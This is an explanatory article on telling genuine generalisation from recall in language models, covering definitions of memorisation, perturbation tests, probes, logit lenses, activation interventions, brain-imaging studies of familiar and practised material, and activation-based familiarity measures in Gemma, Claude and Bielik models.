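# Reading a model's activations to tell genuine learning from recall

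## What is the difference between learning and recall, and how can activations be read?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. The finished model can answer questions, only some of which appeared in that collection. When it completes "7 × 8 =" with "56", the output looks the same whether the model retrieved a fact that appeared thousands of times in training or carried out something like a multiplication.

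To tell these cases apart, researchers can change the question and see what happens to the answer, or they can examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input.

The model acquires both routes to "56" in training, so in the everyday sense it has learned something either way. In recall, it retrieves the answer from stored training content. A model generalises when it gives right answers on inputs absent from training, using a procedure or regularity that covers them. People who ask whether a model has "genuinely learned" arithmetic usually mean generalisation.

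### What counts as memorisation

The word memorisation has several competing definitions, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

The strictest test of recall is verbatim reproduction. A tester gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the tester usually supplies 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and checks for the next 50. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes a softer version, which uses the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation without requiring an exact match.

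Even within this sense, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted secret strings in a model's training data and then trained the model further on unrelated material. In one condition, a score based on the first 20 tokens hardly changed, while the share of secrets the model reproduced exactly fell from 100% to 88%, because the damage was to a later token. In another condition, the score changed but exact reproduction did not, because about 99% of the change came from the ordinary words before the secret.

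Researchers also disagree about whether a verbatim completion proves that a model saw the text in training. Some have reported models completing text that was absent from the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) replies that the supposedly unseen passages in these experiments included near-duplicates of training text, and that a claim of memorisation needs a matched comparison.

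A second definition is counterfactual, and *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) sets it out formally. Train many models on different random subsets of the data, and for an example x compute:

memorisation of x = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

A stranger's phone number would score high because a model can't produce it unless it was in its training data, whereas an easy sum would score near zero. Computing the score requires many training runs, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The score can also disagree sharply with the verbatim test. For example, a model may recite a national anthem perfectly, but if the data contains thousands of copies, leaving one out barely changes the result, so that copy scores close to zero.

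The third definition of memorisation is poor generalisation from familiar reasoning problems to modified versions of them. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. It can be applied without access to the training data, but poor generalisation may have causes other than memorisation.

Recall includes retrieving a stored fact as well as reproducing text verbatim. Models often learn a fact without memorising any document that states it (*FictionalQA*, 2025). A model that has stored the capital of Australia this way is still recalling it when it answers, even if it cannot reproduce any sentence from the encyclopedia that contained it.

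### Seen or unseen, recalled or computed

A model may or may not have seen an input in training, and it may either retrieve its answer or compute it, so all four combinations are possible.

| | Answer recalled | Answer computed |
|---|---|---|
| **Input seen in training** | "7 × 8 =", answered from a stored times table | A sum that appeared in the training text, which the model works out anyway |
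| **Input not seen in training** | An altered version of a famous riddle, answered with the original's solution | "4,817 + 2,946 =", worked out for the first time |

The evidence suggests that more than two cells of the table matter, because a model doesn't always recall the answers to old questions and compute the answers to new ones.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine language models, running without extended written reasoning, correctly answered 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. Human participants correctly answered 50.5%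 of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the altered versions were not the harder set.

Some of this may come from a habit of looking for tricks in anything that resembles a riddle, rather than from recalling a particular solution. But to measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this pattern if the models were at least partly retrieving remembered solutions. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of error in somewhat older models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and named it in their title, *PHANTOM RECALL*.

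The opposite corner of the table, a familiar question with a computed answer, is harder to demonstrate. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a public set of school mathematics problems that the models may well have seen before. They selected problems that a model could answer with no written reasoning, since recall was the obvious suspicion there, and edited one number in each to change the answer. Still without written reasoning, the models gave the old answer roughly 30% of the time. Even this figure overstates recall, because about a tenth of the edited problems still had their original answer. For most of the problems, then, the models did not simply repeat a stored number. The test counts only matches with the old answer, so it doesn't show whether the models computed the new one correctly.

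People often confuse these two contrasts with a third, between questions that ask for a fact and questions that require reasoning. Hong and colleagues give "What is the capital city of the USA?" as an example of the first kind and "(5+2)*3" as an example of the second. This third contrast is a property of the question, so a model could still answer a reasoning question like (5+2)*3 by recalling a stored answer.

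### What behaviour alone can settle

The riddle and number-changing experiments are both behavioural tests, which use only questions and answers. Such tests take two main forms. In one, the tester rewords a question but keeps its meaning, on the theory that a model relying on memorised wording will answer less accurately. In the other, the tester changes the question so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model still gives the old one.

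Rewording is the weaker of the two. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that finding a test question online does not prove that a model memorised it, and therefore looks for a fall in accuracy when the question is paraphrased. But a model may remember an answer without relying on the question's exact wording. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on security puzzles that require recovering a hidden string from a program. On one collection, where models could recall some of the strings from the puzzle's description alone, renaming and paraphrasing changed the success rate by at most 5 points. Success fell on another collection, where there was little sign of recall. Treating a fall as proof of memorisation would therefore have identified the wrong collection.

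A model can also fail altered questions for reasons unrelated to memory. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on school mathematics in which reordering the premises cut accuracy by over 30% and adding one clause cut it by up to 65%. But an added clause can make a problem harder. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, which leave the solution steps intact, from hard ones that require further skills, and a drop in accuracy on the hard ones could reflect either reliance on memory or a lack of those skills. Other changes make the text difficult to process. When *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical transformations to competition problems, leading models mostly coped, apart from one that refused many of the transformed prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy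 on average, partly because the transformations broke the text into unhelpful tokens.

Careful experimental design can narrow down where a model's answers came from. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in a document with fictitious ones and asked questions that the document answers. All nine models did significantly worse on questions where the replacement changed the answer. Where the answer stayed the same, the effect ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 1.5-point gain. Stored knowledge seems to have helped with the real documents, but these figures don't show which individual answers it supplied.

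That last difficulty applies to any test that alters a question, because a model might recall the answer to the original and then compute the answer to the variant. Behavioural tests give rates over many questions, but to learn how a model reached a particular answer, researchers have to look at its internal processing.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes how transformers work. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each with two components. The attention component moves information between tokens, so that the list for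 "=" in "7 × 8 =" can include information about the 7 and the 8. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately, and often takes part in retrieving stored facts.

Neither component overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there, so for any one token the list after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention and m(ℓ) that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It follows that h(ℓ) equals the token's starting list plus everything that any layer up to ℓ has added, which is what allows an investigator to ask which layer contributed what. After the last layer, an output step multiplies the final list by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores become probabilities, and the model picks its next token from them.

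### Probes

The commonest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier that an investigator trains to predict some property from them. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate labelled examples.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and we wanted to know whether the model had met an input in training. Three seen inputs give the activations (4, 3), (5, 2) and (3, 1), whose average is (4, 2). Three unseen inputs give (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 4), whose average is (2, 4). The simplest choice of w is the difference between the averages, (2, −2), or (1, −1) after rescaling. The score is the first number minus the second. Zero is a natural threshold, and it correctly separates the six examples used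 to choose w.

The probe should be judged on examples that were not used to train it. Suppose three new seen inputs score 4, 2 and −1, and three new unseen ones score 1, −2 and −3. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly. A more common measure, the AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In this example, the seen input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one seen and one unseen input, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

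High accuracy can still mislead, because the probe may be picking up something other than the property it is meant to detect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that has since become standard. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They also created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can only do well by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a more flexible probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. By this measure, the linear probe's success was far more informative, with a selectivity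 of 26.0 points against 4.5 for the more flexible probe.

The check has critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. Later work adapts the control to the shortcut that seems likely. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning, and such a probe could score well by reading only the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average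 of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

Random labels do not protect against a detector picking up a real signal other than the intended one, which is probably the greater danger here. For example, a test set might contain 50 recalled answers and 50 computed ones, where 40 of the recalled answers but only 10 of the computed ones belong to questions the model met in training. A detector that perfectly identifies familiar questions, and nothing else, would achieve an AUROC of 0.80 as a detector of recall, even though it has no information about how the model produced its answers. On familiar questions alone, its AUROC would drop to 0.5.

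Researchers who look for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, want exactly such a familiarity signal, meaning an internal measure that differs because of exposure. Someone who wants to detect genuine learning needs a measure that still separates recalled from computed answers when familiarity is equal. The altered riddle shows how badly the two can come apart: a perfect detector of novel input would flag it as new, and the model would be answering from memory. (Whether computing an answer amounts to understanding it is a further dispute.)

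### The logit lens

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no labelled examples, because it reuses the model's own output step. An investigator multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the final one, and sees which tokens rank highest. Repeating this at every layer shows where the model's eventual answer first takes the top rank. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens on mathematics problems to record how high the first token of the correct answer ranked at each layer.

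The method assumes that middle layers store information in the format the output step uses, which is often untrue. A variant, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction to each layer. Barez and colleagues warn that this correction may hide intermediate steps, because it is trained to bring every layer's reading closer to the final output. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation tends to influence the model's later output, and it appears to work best in the middle layers.

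### Interventions

Probes and lenses show that information is present in an activation, but not that the model uses it, a limitation Barez and colleagues stress repeatedly. A layer may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it. To test whether the model uses the information, an investigator has to intervene by changing an activation during processing and checking whether the output changes.

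Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation. In the two-number example, adding three times (1, −1) to the unseen input (2, 4) turns it into (5, 1), and its score goes from −2 to 4. If the direction matters to the model, it should now treat the input as familiar. Ablation removes a direction. The formula is

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

and it turns (5, 1) into (3, 3), where the probe's score is zero. If performance on some task then suffers, the model was probably relying on what the probe had read.

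Patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on "7 × 8 =", save the residual stream at some layer, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "7 × 9 =". If the output switches from 63 to 56, that activation carried information that decides the answer. Researchers can find where that information is by trying different layers and tokens.

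Interventions give better evidence than probes, but they can also mislead. A steering direction found on one kind of input may not work on another, and adding a direction can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Models often hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged output after ablation does not prove that the model wasn't using the information. *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* (2026) makes this point in its title. If a newly trained probe can still read the property from the edited activations, the ablation has not removed it.

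## What do brain scans show about new and practised problems?

Psychologists compared brain responses to familiar and unfamiliar material long before anyone could do the same with a language model. Unlike most people who study commercial models, they can teach the material themselves, so they know exactly what each participant has seen.

### What the scanners measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly. When a group of neurons becomes active, the body supplies it with oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygenation. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020), a review for legal readers, describes scanners that image the whole brain every second or two. Each image is made up of cubes 2 to 3 mm across, called voxels. A voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so its reading is a total over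 cells that may be doing different things. The blood response is also slow, peaking 4 to 6 seconds after a region becomes active (Rissman and Murphy, 2024, *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*).

The main alternative is electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes over milliseconds but locates their source only roughly, and it largely misses deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Single readings are noisy, so researchers usually average many.

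### Repetition suppression and the old/new effects

When someone sees the same picture twice, some of the brain regions that process it respond more weakly the second time. Psychologists call this repetition suppression and usually take it as a sign that the brain processes the repeated picture more easily.

Repetition suppression can also help test whether two stimuli, such as a face seen from the front and from the side, engage the same neurons. An ordinary scan cannot show this, because the two views might activate the same voxel through different cells. We can show the front view repeatedly until the response falls from, say, 10 units to 6, and then switch to the side view. If the response stays near 6, the two views probably engage the same neurons. If it returns to 10, the side view has engaged different neurons. This inference assumes that the fall came from the neurons rather than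 from a change in how the blood supply responds.

EEG voltage curves differ between items people have encountered before and items that are new to them. These differences are known as old/new effects. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* (Ambrus, 2024) describes the two best known. The FN400 appears over the front of the head about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the item is presented. Many researchers link it to familiarity, the sense of knowing something without remembering where from. The late parietal component, at roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds, seems to accompany remembering details of the earlier encounter.

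These effects come from separate experiments with different materials, so it was unclear how much they had in common. Ambrus trained classifiers on data from one experiment and tested them on data from another. The test data came from 22 people who had looked at photographs of friends, relatives and strangers without having to make any memory judgement. The training data came from five other experiments, two with faces and the others with music, objects, and pairings of objects with scenes.

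Classifiers trained on faces worked on the new faces from about 200 milliseconds. Those trained on music or on object-scene pairings worked mostly after 400 milliseconds. For single objects, the signal transferred early if people found the object merely familiar, but only late if they remembered seeing it. The late signal seems fairly general, while the early one depends more on the material and the kind of memory. *EEG-based multivariate and univariate analyses* (2025) also found a late signal, with classifiers separating studied words from new ones only after 500 milliseconds.

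Ambrus also trained classifiers on people's mistakes, including new objects they had called old. These classifiers still picked out the faces people really knew. So at least part of the shared signal must reflect the impression, sometimes mistaken, of having seen something before.

### Feeling that a face is familiar and having seen it

Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, measured how far people's impressions of whether they had seen a face differed from the facts. Sixteen people studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later, they lay in an fMRI scanner and saw 400 faces, half of them studied and half new. They rated each face using five buttons, ranging from recollecting it to being confident that it was new. They were right 71% of the time. Their mistakes were useful because they let the team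 hold a face's history constant while the person's impression varied, and vice versa.

The team trained classifiers on patterns of activity across about 23,000 voxels, with these results:

| Faces the classifier had to separate | Held constant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Studied faces called old, new faces called new | Neither | 0.83 |
| Studied faces called old, studied faces called new | Actual history | 0.75 |
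| New faces called old, new faces called new | Actual history | 0.70 |
| Studied faces and new faces, all called old | Response | 0.59 |
| Studied faces and new faces, all called new | Response | 0.51 |

On the top row alone, we might think that the classifier could detect whether a person had seen a face. The other rows suggest that it was mostly detecting whether the person thought so. (Rissman and Murphy's later review gives the 0.83 as an accuracy of 83%. The accuracy in the original paper was 76%.)

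The table exaggerates the gap somewhat. People made few confident mistakes, so the bottom two comparisons use only low-confidence responses, which are harder to classify. When the team limited the two middle comparisons to low-confidence responses too, the AUROCs fell to 0.67 and 0.66. These are still higher than 0.59 and 0.51. Rissman and colleagues suspect that even the 0.59 may come from small leftover differences in how familiar the faces felt.

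In a second experiment, seven people first judged whether each face was male or female, so it did not matter whether they had seen it before. The AUROC for distinguishing studied faces from new ones was 0.56, not reliably above chance. It rose to 0.71 when the same people had to say whether they recognised the faces. During the male/female task, some visual regions showed repetition suppression on average, but the effect was too weak and variable to classify individual faces.

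Previous exposure may leave traces that fMRI classifiers miss. Kafkas and Montaldi (2015), in *The pupillary response discriminates between subjective and objective familiarity and novelty*, measured people's pupils while they judged pictures of objects. When people made mistakes, an early part of the pupil's response varied with whether they had seen the object, and a later part with whether they believed they had. Fandakova, Johnson and Ghetti (2021), in *Distinct neural mechanisms underlie subjective and objective recollection*, separated accuracy from the feeling of remembering by varying the incorrect answer choices in a memory test. One arrangement produced higher accuracy and more activity in the superior parietal lobe, while the other produced a stronger feeling of recollection and more activity in different regions, including the precuneus.

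The items themselves can also mislead a classifier, because some faces are more memorable than others to almost everyone. *Dissociating neural markers of stimulus memorability and subjective recognition during episodic retrieval* (Bainbridge and Rissman, 2018) reanalysed the 2010 scans to examine this effect. If the memorable faces had all been in the studied set, a classifier could have succeeded by detecting memorability. The original researchers guarded against this by rotating the faces, so that faces studied by some participants were new to others.

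Even a reliable sign that someone knows something would not show how they learned it. Murphy and Rissman describe a 2015 experiment in which one group planned and carried out a staged theft, a second group only planned it, and a third learned half of the details in a neutral setting. A classifier could detect who knew the details, but could not reliably identify a person's group.

### Drilled and new arithmetic

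Arithmetic training studies offer the closest human parallel to the contrast between recalled and computed answers in models. Participants practise a small set of hard problems, such as 36 × 8, until they know the answers by heart. Researchers then scan their brains while they solve the practised problems and new ones.

In adults, practised problems usually produce less activity than new ones in the frontal lobes and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain that is involved in handling quantities. They produce relatively more in the left angular gyrus, a nearby region. *Flexible transfer of knowledge in mental arithmetic* (2009) gives the standard interpretation that people have switched from calculating the answer to retrieving it.

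But practised problems are also more familiar, so these scans alone cannot show which difference matters. Researchers can get round this by asking people how they solved each problem. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) cites an fMRI study of 28 adults in which the angular gyrus was most active for answers people said they had retrieved. In *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, Grabner and De Smedt (2012) describe their earlier experiment, which also took account of problem size. Among the larger problems, slow brain waves in the theta range were stronger when people reported retrieving the answer than calculating it. This is closer to the contrast we want, though it relies on people's accounts of their own thinking.

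Delazer, Ischebeck and colleagues (2005), in *Learning by strategies and learning by drill*, taught 16 adults two invented operations over five days, using a different method for each. For one operation, participants received a rule, such as subtracting the first number from the second, adding 1, and adding the second number again, so that 4 and 13 give (13 − 4) + 1 + 13 = 23. For the other, they saw only problems with their answers and had to memorise them. They practised six problems of each kind, 90 times each.

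After training, people answered both sets at about the same speed. They got 95.8% of the rule-learned problems right and 76.0% of the drilled ones. The difference was much larger on new problems, where they got 77.6% right with the operation whose rule they knew and 15.1% with the drilled one. They took 6.7 seconds on average to apply the rule to new problems, compared with 2.6 seconds on the practised ones. With the drilled operation, they answered new problems as quickly as old ones, which suggests they were guessing.

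By the last day, however, people had mostly stopped using the rule on the problems they had practised. They reported retrieving the answer 78% of the time and applying the rule about 12% of the time. They could generalise, but on familiar problems they usually didn't need to. Evidence that someone recalled a particular answer therefore doesn't show that they lack a general method, and if we had only scans of these people retrieving answers, we could easily conclude by mistake that they had learned by rote.

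The scans cover only the nine people left after exclusions, and they showed the usual pattern. New problems produced more activity around the right intraparietal sulcus and in the inferior frontal gyri than practised problems with the same rule, while practised problems produced more in both angular gyri. The method of learning also seemed to matter, as drilled problems produced more activity in an area extending to the left angular gyrus, and rule-learned problems produced more in a different part of the precuneus, which Delazer and colleagues tentatively connect with visual imagery. But some of this difference could come from the minority of answers that people still worked out. The statistical method also limits the conclusions to these nine people.

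Later work casts doubt on the role of the angular gyrus. Most training studies scanned people only after practice, but Bloechle, Huber and colleagues, in *Fact Learning in Complex Arithmetic* (2016), scanned 32 adults before and after it. In the second scan, practised problems produced more activity in the left angular gyrus than new ones, as in earlier studies. But activity there for the practised problems had not changed since the first scan, whereas activity in and around the hippocampus had. The team suggests that the angular gyrus may be involved in attention rather than retrieval. They also point out that "more activity" there usually means a smaller drop below the resting level.

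Children do not show the usual adult pattern either. In *Reduction but no shift in brain activation after arithmetic learning in children* (Soltanlou, Artemenko and colleagues, 2018), 20 children of about 11 practised multiplication for two weeks. The share of answers they reported retrieving rose from 19% to 38%. Among the harder problems, frontal activity was lower for practised than for unpractised ones, as in adults. But activity in the left angular gyrus was lower too, mainly because it had risen for the unpractised problems.

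There are several possible reasons. Children may rely more on the hippocampus, which the team could not observe because their infrared light reaches only the outer part of the brain. The tasks also differed, as the children wrote down their answers at their own pace, while adults in scanners often choose between two options.

Other measures do suggest that retrieval and calculation differ in children. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, Brunner, Koren and colleagues (2021) found EEG differences in 31 children that resembled those in adults, with stronger theta waves during retrieval. But they compared small problems that the children retrieved with large ones that they calculated, so difficulty may explain part of the result.

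### Reverse inference

Suppose a scan shows that someone's left angular gyrus is active during a sum, and we conclude that they are retrieving the answer. This is a reverse inference. The experiments established that the region tends to be active when people retrieve answers, and we are reasoning backwards from the activity to the mental process. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed this kind of argument in 2006 using Bayes' rule, which here gives

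P(retrieval | active) = P(active | retrieval) × P(retrieval) / P(active)

where P(active) is the chance that the region is active for any reason:

P(active) = P(active | retrieval) × P(retrieval) + P(active | calculation) × P(calculation)

Activity in the region is stronger evidence of retrieval if the region is rarely active during calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that a person retrieves half of their answers and calculates the rest, and that the region is active in 80% of retrievals and 20% of calculations. The probability of retrieval, given activity, is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. If the region is still active in 80% of retrievals but also in 60% of calculations, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57, only slightly higher than the 0.50 we started with.

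The base rate also matters. If we keep the more selective region but suppose the person retrieves only 10% of their answers, the result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31, so most of the activity now comes from calculation.

The left angular gyrus is not specific to arithmetic. Grabner and De Smedt report that in an earlier fMRI study, it also became more active after people practised counting the faces of three-dimensional shapes. But people could memorise the answers to these problems too, so the region's activity could still be a sign of retrieval in general. Bloechle and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that view, because their participants learned the answers without any change in the region's activity.

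Classifiers reduce the problem because they use a whole pattern of activity and researchers can measure their errors on new data. But those error rates apply only to the conditions tested. For example, a classifier trained to separate retrieval from calculation will label a guessed answer as one or the other. Murphy and Rissman add that the real-world rate of false memories is unknown, so it is hard to say how much a court could trust a positive result.

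The same reasoning applies to a probe that detects recall in a language model. How common recall is does not affect the probe's AUROC, but it does affect the probability that a flagged answer was recalled. A probe that works well on a test set with equal numbers of recalled and computed answers could produce mostly false alarms on a set where recall is rare.

### How far the comparison with models goes

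The experimental logic of these brain studies applies well to language models. Rissman and colleagues applied a form of logistic regression to a list of voxel readings, and a linear probe does much the same with a list of activations. A probe meant to detect whether a model has seen a question before might instead be detecting the model's confidence in its answer. To check, researchers can compare seen and unseen questions that the model answered with equal confidence, much as Rissman's team compared studied and new faces to which participants gave the same response.

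The controls in these studies can also be applied to models. Rotating the faces across participants corresponds to randomly choosing which items go into a model's training data. Nobody could then tell the included and excluded items apart from their text alone, so any remaining difference must come from training. Bloechle and colleagues' design has an even cleaner equivalent, because a developer can keep a copy of the model from before training and run both versions on the same problems.

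An fMRI scan combines the signals from huge numbers of cells, whereas researchers with access to a model can record every activation exactly and intervene on any of them. A scan of a healthy volunteer can show that a region is active during retrieval, but not that retrieval depends on it.

Brains also change while researchers are studying them. Murphy and Rissman note that testing a memory can strengthen or alter it. Bloechle and colleagues needed a new set of unpractised problems for their second scan because participants had already seen the earlier set during the first. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so a researcher can give it the same question repeatedly in separate runs without teaching it anything. Repetition suppression has no direct equivalent across those runs, because the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.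 If a question appears twice within one prompt, the activations can differ the second time because the model can draw on the earlier copy.

The comparison between brains and models is weakest for effort. Frontal activity may fall with practice because the problem becomes easier. It may also fall because the problem takes less time, since Soltanlou and colleagues point out that a longer period of work can look like stronger activation. A transformer applies the same layers to every token, and a single pass takes the same amount of computation for an easy input as for a hard one of equal length. Lower activations therefore don't mean that the model did less computation, and the sparser activity that some researchers report on unfamiliar input needs a different explanation.

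Models that write out their reasoning are a partial exception, because they can use more tokens on harder problems. Researchers who compare such models with brain scans of people playing games therefore have to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of reasoning length.

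## Can activations show that a model has met a name or passage before?

Names are a good first test of familiarity because a name rarely reveals facts about the person. If a model can state a basketball player's birthplace, it has probably stored that fact, since a model that had never encountered the player could only guess or decline to answer.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for signs of familiarity using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

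h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is its strength. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers call a direction and its strength a feature, and they can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then examined the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

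separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Some features scored highly on all four kinds of name, and the best were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The team also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, these songs activated the unknown-name features more often and the known-name features less often.

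Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it could not answer. When they added the unknown-name direction to the model's activations, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. The same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they stopped every part of the model from writing in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

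The features also seem to influence retrieval. Some attention components in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was known.

The added directions were about twice as large as the residual stream, so the steering results show that such a direction can change the model's behavior, but not how much it normally does so. Removing the direction reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it.

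Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, its developer, Claude declines to answer by default, and features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, switch this default off. When a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact, it may make something up. The paper uses the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example.

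In the Gemma experiments, a name counted as "known" if the model could state facts about it. A player who appeared in thousands of team lists could still count as unknown, so these features are not a direct record of what was in the training data.

### How concentrated the activity is

Sparse autoencoders are used to find particular directions in a model's activations. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used a cruder measure, how widely activity is spread across a layer's neurons. The study tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model, with between 1.5 and 11 billion weights. Each version received 504 questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones in each group. A typical question, in Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." Brzezinka took the main measurements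 at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

The idea was that retrieving a memory should strongly activate a few neurons, while making something up should spread the activity more widely. One way to measure this is the inverse participation ratio, or IPR, which comes from physics. For neurons with activations a₁, a₂ and so on, we first calculate each neuron's share of the total squared activity, and then add up the squares of those shares:

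pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

IPR = p₁² + p₂² + …

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If their activations are (3, 1, 0, 0), the squares are 9, 1, 0 and 0, and the shares are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The IPR is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the activations are (2, 2, 1, 1), the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the IPR is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 2.9 in the second. Brzezinka also used entropy, a related measure that rises as activity spreads out.

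The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every group and every model. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. These are the results for athletes:

| Bielik model | Famous or invented: probe | Famous or invented: spread of activity | Famous or obscure: spread of activity | Obscure or invented: spread of activity | Famous athletes described correctly in all five answers |
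|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 |

Each AUROC comes from the best-scoring layer, and selecting that layer could make a useless measure look good. To check for this, Brzezinka repeated the whole search 10,000 times with shuffled labels. Only about one search in twenty scored above roughly 0.71, and none matched the real result. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the athletes and tested the measure on the other half, its AUROC still averaged 0.93 to 0.97.

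A more serious worry is that invented names may simply look odd. The comparison between famous and obscure athletes reduces this worry, because it uses only real names and the separation was just as good. But the models should know almost nothing about either obscure or invented athletes, so a pure measure of familiarity would score about 0.5 when comparing those two groups. The actual scores of 0.70 to 0.82 suggest that the text of the names also affects the result.

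The wording of the question matters too. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes when questions about cities began with "What is" and questions about people began with "Who is". When both kinds of question used the same wording, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities in every model, although probes trained on cities still did less well on writers.

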